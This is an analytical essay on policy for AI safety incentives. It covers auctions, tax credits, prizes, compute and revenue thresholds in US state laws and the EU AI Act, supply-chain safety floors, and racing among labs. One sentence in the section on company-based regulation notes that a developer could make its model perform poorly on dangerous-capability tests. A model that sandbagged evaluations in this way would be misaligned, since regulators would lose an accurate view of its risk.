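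Developers in the model have private values for deployment and for the premium, but they all share one function that turns spending into compliance, so the model leaves out differences in safety cost. To support this function, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on a dataset of faces. As they raised the share of minority faces from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal errors between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is evidence that a given developer must spend more to comply better, but not that different developers must spend the same amount for the same level of compliance.

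### Two firms with different safety costs

Suppose two firms have both met the threshold and each values the premium at $8 million. An extra unit of safety work costs the cheap firm $1 million and the costly firm $2 million, and each knows the other's cost. The costly firm will never do more than 4 extra units, because 4 units would cost it the full $8 million. The cheap firm can therefore do 4 units, be sure of winning and keep $4 million.

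Each firm has to be unpredictable, because otherwise its rival would either do slightly more or give up. In equilibrium, the cheap firm does between 0 and 4 extra units, with every amount equally likely. The costly firm does nothing extra half the time and otherwise chooses from the same range. The costly firm then breaks even on average whatever amount it chooses in that range, and the cheap firm makes an average of $4 million.

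Average extra units of safety work for a premium worth $8 million:

| Firms in the pair | Extra units at each firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two cheap firms | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| Two costly firms | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| One cheap, one costly | 2 and 1 | 3 |

The mixed pair produces less safety than even two costly firms would, because the costly firm often gives up and the cheap one then has less reason to try hard. Each spends $2 million on average, but the cheap firm gets twice as much safety for the money, so spending no longer shows which model is safer. The cheap firm also wins the premium three times out of four. If the cheap firm has low capability and the costly firm has high capability, the premium therefore usually goes to the developer whose safety work averts less harm.

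The regulator could make the contest even by counting each of the costly firm's units twice. The cheap firm would then do 4 extra units on average and the costly one 2, which doubles the total. But the regulator has to know which firm has the lower costs. The cheap firm earns nothing from this contest if it admits that its costs are low, and $4 million if it convinces the regulator that they are high.

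The damage would be smaller if no firm knew anything about its rival's costs. A developer with premium value v and unit cost c would then bid as if its unit cost were 1 and it valued the premium at v/c, and the formula of Bornstein and colleagues could be applied to that ratio. This assumption might suit a scheme with hundreds of similar firms. But at the frontier, a handful of companies watch each other closely, and a start-up probably knows when it has little chance against a company with a large safety team.

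### Paying for work that would happen anyway

A subsidy doesn't discourage developers the way a contest can, because every developer that does the work gets the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit in the United States for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer must spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on how it will manage risks as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

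It is unclear how much money this would provide. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a company that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a $10 million benefit. He describes the $10 million as income on which the company would pay no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that saves $2.1 million, or about 5% of what the company spent on research. An ordinary tax credit would cut the company's tax by the full $10 million. The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests letting companies deduct an additional 50% of their safety costs, which at the same rate would save them 10.5 cents per dollar spent.

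The rule about last year's spending is meant to stop the government from paying for research that companies would have done anyway. However, Haykel applies the 25% credit to all qualifying spending, not just the increase. Suppose a company spent $38 million last year and already planned to spend $40 million this year. It would get $10 million without changing its plans, while a credit on only the increase would give it $0.5 million. In an industry where budgets of every kind are growing fast, many companies would presumably qualify with the spending they had already planned.

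The rule has more effect on a company that planned to cut its spending. If the company spent $38 million last year and planned to spend $30 million this year, it would have to spend just over $8 million more than planned to qualify, but would then receive a credit of about $9.5 million. So the proposal may be better at preventing cuts than at increasing spending.

If the regulator pays only for increases in research spending, an extra dollar earns a company 25 cents this year but raises next year's baseline, so a growing company then loses the same 25 cents. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline at a past year's spending. However, start-ups founded since then would have no baseline and could claim for all their research spending.

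### Who applies for a subsidy?

The regulator should also care about which developers respond to the subsidy. Suppose, as before, that the four developers expect to pay for half the harm they cause, and that the regulator adds a subsidy of $2 million per unit of safety work.

Effects of the subsidy, with money in millions of dollars:

| Developer | Units without it | Units with it | Payment | Developer's gain | Society's gain |
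|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap-high | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Costly-high | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Cheap-low | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Costly-low | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Half of the $24 million pays for work that the developers would have done without it. This share is 60% at the high-need developers and a third at the low-need ones, because developers with more to fear from liability were already doing more. As with the flat subsidy on its own, all of society's gain comes from the two high-need developers. An evaluator who looked only at how much new work each dollar bought would wrongly conclude that the low-need developers were the better recipients.

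Applying for a subsidy usually takes some effort and money, which affects who applies. If applying costs $3 million, costly-low stays out, which the regulator doesn't mind. The regulator would also like to keep cheap-low out without losing costly-high, but each of them gains exactly $4 million from the subsidy. No application cost can therefore deter cheap-low while attracting costly-high, but a test of dangerous capabilities could.

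The conditions attached to real proposals also affect which developers take part. An ordinary tax credit is worthless, at least that year, to a company that owes no tax. Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive cash or sell the credit. The duty to publish may deter companies whose safety methods are valuable trade secrets, while those with few secrets to protect can comply easily.

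A research credit also does little to offset the cost of delay. Suppose a month of testing costs a developer $10 million in staff and computing and $90 million in lost revenue. A 25% credit on staff and computing lowers the total cost by only 2.5%. If delay makes up most of the safety cost at the frontier, as seems likely, the credit gives the least help to some of the developers that need it most.

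Which developer to subsidise also depends on how much risk each one sees. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* considers two competing developers, one of which worries more about disaster. Subsidising the more worried developer is typically better if its rival sees almost no risk. When the gap is smaller, the answer is unclear, and subsidising the less worried developer is sometimes better.

### When ordinary work becomes safety work

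A subsidy also gives companies a reason to label more of their work as safety work. The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation covers eight areas, including data privacy, transparency and research on how people and AI systems work together. Any company selling a chatbot to businesses would do some of this without a subsidy. If it relabelled $40 million of such work, it could claim $10 million. If inspectors caught one false claim in ten, the earlier rule for audits would require a penalty of at least $100 million.

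Arbel (2026) also favours a credit in *Catalytic Regulation*. He says the most serious objection to it is that safety research is difficult to tell from capability research. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, even without any particular effort on safety. He replies that AI companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities. It would therefore be irrational for them to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research, especially given the risk to their reputations.

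This answers the worry about diversion better than the worry about relabelling. A company can relabel without redirecting any money or wanting more capability research. It only has to change how it describes a project it would have funded anyway, and the tax saving is all profit.

Arbel also relies on audits, whose design he leaves to a companion article. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), an earlier draft of that article, proposes detailed safety documentation and industry benchmarks, and notes that the US tax authority already has experience judging research claims. That experience should help with invented expenses, but it may help less with real expenses on work that makes a model both safer and more useful, because even specialists could disagree about how to label such work.

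Subsidising a short list of easily verified services, such as independent tests or security inspections, would avoid some of these arguments. A developer would have difficulty passing off product engineering as testing invoiced by an outside company. But the list would leave out new ideas, which are a large part of what the research credits are meant to encourage.

### Credits, purchases and medals

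Arbel cites the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases, as a precedent for his credit. He argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the Act's credit changed where they spent the next dollar. AI companies are in a similar position. He notes that OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team only 1% or 2%.

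Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the following decades. But the Act also gave their makers seven years of exclusive sales, so these approvals can't all be attributed to the tax credit. The government also checks a drug before approving it, while the tax authority has no similar approval to rely on when judging whether a piece of safety research has succeeded.

Arbel would also give a tax credit to people and businesses that use certified AI systems, perhaps 10% of what they pay. This would reach foreign developers too, just as American credits for efficient appliances led manufacturers in Korea and Japan to redesign their products. Relabelling would be harder because developers would have to earn the certificate. But a model too weak to help with a cyberattack might pass a safety test with very little work. Unless the certificate took capability into account, much of the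 money could go to the customers of low-need developers.

His other proposals rely less on cash. Developers that lead on safety could get priority in government purchasing and quicker security clearances. Those that patent a safety technique could earn modest royalties but would have to license it to everyone. Royalties, unlike a research credit, would address the problem of competitors copying a discovery that one company paid for. A regulator without a budget might be able to offer priority in purchasing, though this would mean little to a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

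Arbel would add a presidential medal for AI safety, awarded to perhaps three organisations a year. He compares it to the Baldrige quality award, which carries no cash prize. According to one government-commissioned analysis, that award's benefits were about 820 times its costs. He also cites a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Neither figure shows how much a medal would change behaviour. Companies that were already safe are more likely to join a programme that honours safe companies, so some of the gap in injury rates probably existed before they joined.

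Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, would offer tax credits but also have the government take back tax benefits from developers that proved unsafe and spend the money on public safety programmes. They see tax incentives as a way to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which they think matters while American policy treats AI as a race. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, similarly argues for using taxation against false answers and copyright infringement. Taking back a benefit is easier to enforce than a large fine, but a developer that has received $10 million in credits can lose only that amount, which is unlikely to deter it from releasing a model worth billions.

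### Prizes and grants in Congress

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators revived in February 2026, would pay for research more directly by setting up "grand challenge" prize competitions for researchers, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill also covers new testing facilities and technical standards. congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) says the prizes favour privacy, representative data and commercial use within the United States, so they are not mainly rewards for making frontier models safe. The same summary criticises the bill for relying on voluntary measures and for costing taxpayers money with no guarantee that companies will take part.

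A House bill, H.R. 6402, would offer grants for studying and building safer models. *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* (congress.wiki) lists industry influence over standards and duplicated bureaucracy among the bill's risks. Other proposals use subsidies to speed up AI adoption. *AI Workforce Training Act* (BillTrack50, 2026) describes a 30% tax credit, worth up to $2,500 per employee each year, for businesses that train their staff in AI.

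A prize can avoid some of the problems of a research credit because the government pays only for a result. Entrants gain nothing by relabelling ordinary work, and the government doesn't have to know what they would have spent otherwise. But it does have to describe the result in advance and be able to check it. A prize for a method that detects stolen model weights might meet both conditions, but a prize for "alignment" would probably lead to disputes over who had won.

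The losers of a prize competition still bear their costs, as in the auction, so a strong favourite can discourage everyone else from competing. This matters less if several teams have a realistic chance of winning, or if the government offers smaller prizes for partial progress. Prizes suit methods that any developer can use once somebody has found them. They are a poor way to get each developer to test its own models, because every company with a dangerous system has to do that testing, including those that would never win a prize.

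## By what measure should safety standards be graded?

Governments mostly require safety work instead of paying for it. For the four developers, the best uniform requirement achieved 71% of the first-best, and one graded by each developer's known need achieved 89%. But legislators don't know those needs, so they have to grade by something they can look up. The main laws use the computing power used to train a model, and three American states add the developer's revenue.

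### How the laws sort developers

American states introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Most concern matters such as faked images or biased hiring software. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in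 the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses among other things, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must summarise their risk assessments at each release and normally report every three months on risks from using their models internally. The act fines only large developers, at most $1 million per violation, so a smaller frontier developer faces no fine under it for ignoring its reporting duties.

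New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million, but the final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. BillTrack50 reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

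Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which copies California's two thresholds and requires a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires audits. Carahsoft lists maximum fines for the Illinois act that match New York's.

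The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 presumes that a model above it has capabilities that create systemic risk, although the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer's revenue affects the maximum fine but not these duties.

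| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue test for stricter duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | none |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | from 2028 | no |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
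| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks from 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The state laws don't say how much safety work a developer must do. A large developer writes its own framework and can be fined for departing from it, which gives it a reason to promise little. In the example, a graded standard required 4 units from the costly-high developer, at a cost of $16 million, so a $1 million fine would not have made it comply even if the fine were certain. At present these laws mainly grade reporting, and they rely on publicity for much of their effect.

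Illinois's governor complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it leaves the state laws in place. A future federal law could replace parts of them. California would let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

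### Which trait each measure tracks

Training compute is a proxy for capability, and therefore for the need for safety measures. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But the link between compute and capability has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It improved largely through reinforcement learning and spending longer on each question, which don't require an enormous initial training run. The smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

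Revenue is a proxy for ability to pay. A company with $500 million in sales can easily afford the few hundred thousand euros that The Future Society estimated for documentation. But it may also lose more from each month of delay, which raises its safety cost. A revenue test can therefore put the strictest duties on the developer for which safety work is most expensive.

Suppose the four developers have the following compute and revenue. The figures are invented, and the last column gives the right amount of safety work for each developer, taken from the first version of the example.

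| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | Treatment by the states | Treatment by the EU | Right amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap-high | 3 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | lighter duties | full duties | 6 units |
| Costly-high | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | full duties | full duties | 3 units |
| Cheap-low | 5 × 10²⁵ | $5 billion | none | full duties | 2 units |
| Costly-low | 10²⁴ | $20 million | none | none | 1 unit |

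The American states misclassify cheap-high. It should do the most safety work of the four, but it has lighter duties than costly-high because it has not yet sold much. The EU puts cheap-high in the right group but also includes cheap-low, whose models are modest. If cheap-high could train an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have no duties in the American states, but the EU would still cover it. A low threshold covers more of the developers that train efficiently, but also more of the harmless ones.

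These errors depend on why safety work is expensive. If the costly-high developer were instead a start-up that had to hire expert testers, and the cheap-high developer were a rich company with its own staff, the revenue test would rank them correctly. Weak evidence on delay and computing suggests that the original arrangement is more realistic near the frontier.

Even fairly rare errors waste much of the benefit of grading. Suppose the regulator sets one standard for developers above a compute threshold and another for those below it, and the threshold sorts a share *a* of developers correctly by need. If errors are equally common in both directions and unrelated to safety cost, the best pair of standards yields an average gain of

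5.33 + 1.33·(2a − 1)²

The figure is 6.67 with perfect sorting, the same as for a standard graded by known need. It falls to 6.19 with 90% accuracy and to 5.81 with 80%, which is barely a third of the way from the uniform standard to perfect grading. Errors lower the figure this much because they put some developers under the wrong standard and also force the regulator to set the two standards closer together.

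### What happens at the threshold

Those figures are calculated as if compute were fixed. But once a rule imposes heavier duties for using more compute, a developer near the threshold has a reason to change how it trains its models.

Suppose the standard requires 4 units of safety work above the threshold and 1.33 below it, as in the standard graded by known need. Moving below the threshold saves cheap-high $7.1 million and costly-high $14.2 million. If either could redesign its training for $10 million to reach the same capability with less compute, costly-high would do so and cheap-high would not. The average gain would fall from 6.67 to 6.2 before counting the redesign, and to 3.7 after subtracting the redesign's average cost of 2.5. The regulator would have done better with the uniform standard, which yields 5.33.

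The threshold also becomes less informative. Before the rule, every developer below the threshold had low need, but now one in three has high need. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim at it. An outsider who checked the proxy on data from before the rule would overestimate how well it worked.

Avoidance is less of a problem when a developer can only get below the threshold by making a weaker model, because a weaker model also needs less strict safety standards. Regulators should therefore prefer a measure that developers can't easily lower without also reducing the danger. Training compute meets this criterion less well than it once did, since developers have found other ways to improve their models.

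Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or work lost when a run fails and restarts. If a model kept learning after release, it would be hard to say when training had ended. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor that stays under the threshold. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

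California's statute counts the computing used for fine-tuning and other changes to an earlier model. That matters because training after the initial run had grown from about 1% of a model's computing to perhaps 10 to 20% by mid-2025. But the statute doesn't mention the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, which can also make it more capable.

Revenue seems harder to manipulate. A company rarely wants to give up sales to avoid publishing a framework, and counting affiliates together stops it from lowering its total by dividing revenue among subsidiaries. The larger problem is that revenue may be only weakly related to need.

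Splitting a large jump in duties into several small ones would reduce the gain from moving below any one threshold. The regulator would then face disputes about measurement at more thresholds, so smaller steps would work best with a figure that outsiders can verify.

Lawmakers can also move the thresholds. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute and revenue meet both criteria better than capability tests, whose results are available only after at least some training. The department can only recommend changes, so a developer that finds a way under the threshold may stay there until the legislature acts.

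### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose choosing which companies to regulate rather than which models, to avoid most arguments about compute. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They expect the list of such companies to change more slowly than the technology, and think generalist lawmakers would find it easier to follow. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups.

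They compare banks with drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. The safety of a bank's products depends on how the whole bank behaves, so a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. An AI service is more like a bank's product because its developer keeps changing it and has to keep defending it against new attacks.

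A rule that applies to the company can cover risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a rival government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each well below the compute threshold.

Regulating companies rather than individual models could also make reporting simpler. California's law requires a new report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, so somebody has to decide which changes are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company disclose at regular intervals whether any of its systems had gained dangerous abilities, and report major decisions in between. It would then matter much less whether an update counted as a new model.

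One objection to using dangerous abilities themselves as the threshold is that developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A duty to report dangerous findings creates the same problem. The objection is weaker if outsiders do the testing. Regulators could use a spending or compute threshold to decide which developers must be tested, and use the results to decide how much safety work each one has to do, but a developer could still deliberately make its model perform poorly on the tests.

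A developer could try to avoid company-based regulation by splitting into several firms, each spending less than $1 billion. But American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and a split would be easy to notice because only five to ten American companies are near the frontier.

A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based regulation may then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. This is a realistic possibility because the best open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. If a developer that spends less can reach last spring's frontier by the autumn, a list of the biggest spenders will leave out some high-need developers. California's legislature noted in the act that smaller companies, or those behind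 the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that call for further legislation.

Spending, like revenue, also doesn't reflect differences in safety cost. Cheap-high and costly-high could both spend $2 billion on research and so face the same duties, even though one should do twice as much safety work as the other. Company-based regulation mainly helps regulators choose whom to watch, and does little to help them decide how strict to be.

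The state laws combine the two approaches. They cover a developer if one of its models exceeds a compute threshold, but many of the duties apply to the whole company, including how it secures its models and manages their internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested such a combination as a reasonable intermediate step. This approach covers a wider range of risks than a rule about individual models, but it still misses any company whose models all stay below the threshold.

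### A weak floor for the last firm in the chain

Many AI products involve two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a use such as travel booking or medical advice. New York's law covers only the first. It exempts companies that merely use other developers' models or build applications on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

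A regulator might prefer to do the opposite and set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for finished products, since their makers know how people will use them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, shows how this could make products less safe. The players in their model move in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the specialist's finished product.
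2. The generalist, which builds the underlying model, agrees with the specialist on how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses how safe to make its model.
4. The specialist adds safety of its own, or abandons the product.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety level of the finished product, because customers pay more for safer products. Suppose the generalist brings safety up to *g* and the specialist adds *s*. Their costs are g² and s², and they split the revenue equally:

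generalist's profit = (g + s)/2 − g²

specialist's profit = (g + s)/2 − s²

Without a floor, each contributes 0.25. Safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49, slightly below what the two companies already achieve. The generalist realises it need not contribute anything, so the specialist must provide all 0.49. This costs the specialist 0.240 of its 0.245 share of the revenue, but it stays because it still makes a tiny profit. The generalist collects 0.245 at no cost, more than it earned before. Safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.49, and the specialist has lost almost all its profit.

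Before the rule, the generalist couldn't do this. If it had contributed nothing, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the generalist's share of revenue would have halved. Now the floor guarantees that somebody else will make up the difference.

The fall in safety can be larger. With these numbers, a floor just above 0.375 lowers safety from 0.5 without a rule to almost 0.375, a drop of about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by continuing to contribute. A floor above 0.5 raises safety. At 0.6, for example, the generalist contributes about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from losing money and dropping the product.

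Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor lowers safety whenever both companies share the revenue. They also find that floors for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to commit to these levels without a rule, but neither could trust the other to follow through.

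### When the floor doesn't backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a similar chain and finds no such effect. One provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. Unsafe answers cost the firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them. Both the provider and the firms can pay for further safety training, and the firms see what the provider has done before deciding how much to add.

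Tsoy attributes the different result to how *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* represents costs, competition and bargaining. Bargaining looks especially important. Tsoy's provider invests in safety before negotiating its fee. If it invests little, each firm expects to spend more on safety and will pay a lower fee. In *The Backfiring Effect*, the companies have already fixed their revenue shares when the generalist invests, so the generalist bears none of the specialist's extra cost.

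In the numerical example, changing only the bargaining removes the effect. Suppose the two companies negotiate a flat fee after the generalist has invested, and the fee splits their remaining joint profit equally. Without a floor, the generalist still contributes 0.25, but the specialist now adds 0.5 because it keeps all the revenue from its own work, bringing safety to 0.75. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.74 and the generalist contributes nothing, the specialist's cost rises to 0.55 and the generalist's profit falls from 0.19 to 0.10. The generalist therefore does better to keep contributing under this or any lower floor.

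So a regulator would need to know how AI companies pay each other. A developer that charges business customers a renegotiable fee resembles Tsoy's provider, while one that takes a fixed percentage of an app's revenue resembles the generalist. No one has tested either model against real contracts.

In Tsoy's model, a weak standard is harmless but may be useless. Suppose each firm wants 10 units of safety training, the provider's work is worth 4 units to the firm, and the firm adds the other 6. The table shows the effects of different standards.

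| Standard | Provider's contribution | Firm's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Finished product must reach 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Finished product must reach 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Provider must contribute 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Provider must contribute 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A modest safety requirement for the provider only shifts work to it from the firms downstream. This may still save money, since the provider does once what every firm would otherwise do for itself. The finished product becomes safer only once the provider does more safety work than the firms wanted in total. A law such as New York's, which puts its duties only on the provider, could therefore lead to substantial new safety work there without making the products people use correspondingly safer.

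Subsidies follow the same pattern. While firms do some safety training themselves, subsidizing them raises the total amount of training, but subsidizing the provider usually just replaces training the firms would have done. Once the firms have stopped, only subsidizing the provider helps. The regulator would therefore have to find out who was doing the last unit of training before deciding whom to subsidize. Higher fines for accidents also raise safety, but they cut profits and may discourage firms from using AI.

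Tsoy finds that competition leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, whereas the provider may invest too little. The provider's work benefits every customer, but its fees capture only part of that benefit. The firms might all be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately. The government could solve this by taxing the participants to subsidise the provider.

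Very strict standards could drive the provider out of the market or make firms give up the technology. Tsoy assumes enforcement is perfect and all firms are alike. The model deals with everyday errors, such as unqualified legal advice, that lose firms money. It doesn't cover catastrophic risks, where most of the harm falls on people who never chose the product, so its finding that competition encourages safety may not apply to the risks the state laws address.

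### Lighter duties for newcomers

Safety requirements can also affect which companies enter the market. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study a newcomer competing with an established AI company. Because an unsafe model would damage its reputation, the established company has to give more weight to safety, which lowers its model's performance. A newcomer has less reputation to lose, so it can match that performance with less data, sometimes much less, which makes the market easier to enter.

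A revenue threshold gives newcomers the same advantage in law. A new company whose model passes 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until its sales exceed $500 million. This may be good for competition, and California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a newcomer that has matched the leaders' models probably needs safety work as much as they do. Because the states use the previous calendar year's revenue, even a very successful newcomer keeps its lighter duties until the following January, by which time it may have released several models.

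## What changes when developers compete or can stay outside the scheme?

Except for the compliance auction and the two-company supply chains, the schemes so far treat each developer as if it were alone, with a fixed safety cost. But a developer that delays a release for testing falls behind rivals that don't, so its safety cost depends on how cautious its rivals have to be.

### Slowing down alone

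Gan's model of competing labs quantifies this. Each of three identical labs chooses the share of its computing that goes to capability research. Safety research again gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A lab that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

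If one lab finishes a month later than planned, it loses 0.25% of its stake from waiting and about 2.5% from worse odds of winning. If all three finish a month later, their odds don't change and each loses only the 0.25%. For a lab with $100 billion at stake, a month's delay costs about $2.7 billion if it delays alone but only $250 million if its rivals delay too. The safety cost an honest lab reports to a regulator would therefore depend heavily on what the regulator asked of the lab's rivals.

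A lab that slows down alone also gets less safety for its money. When all three labs delay, each benefits from the whole reduction in danger, but when one delays, it gets only a third of that reduction. It will therefore slow down alone only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly an early finish improves the odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this comes to 0.083. (For small amounts, cumulative hazard is roughly the probability of catastrophe.) Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, a cut of 0.0025 is enough.

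Outcomes in Gan's model:

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| An early finish matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| An early finish matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| An early finish doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

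The first row is an input rather than a finding. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The other rows follow from those choices. The labs still finish under the common rule, which looks almost like a ban, because their total computing doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months.

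Gan also estimates how much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from each lab's neglect of the danger to the others. The split depends on which cause is removed from the model first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest explains 44% of it. The case for a common rule therefore depends less on these assumptions than any claim about which cause matters more.

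If one lab adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

### Why the accord may not slow anyone down

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for four layers of control at each signatory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord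 on Thursday*.

None of this limits how much computing a lab can use for capability research, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much from speed. The audits could still raise safety effort. But if every lab had to use 25% of its computing for safety, racing labs would put the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. It would be 4% with the same safety effort under a common rule.

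These labs would have no computing left for customers. The model's weakness here is that it leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so nothing discourages such an extreme choice. The model also treats safety work as separate from speed. In practice, an auditor's bad report might delay a release, as OpenAI's internal tests delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The accord would then slow the race a little, though Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore look for a lenient auditor, as it can with private regulators.

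Companies' behavior also depends on what they believe about the prize. At the signing, Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Labs that agreed with him would behave like those in the third row of the table, where an early finish matters twice as much.

### A race in the laboratory

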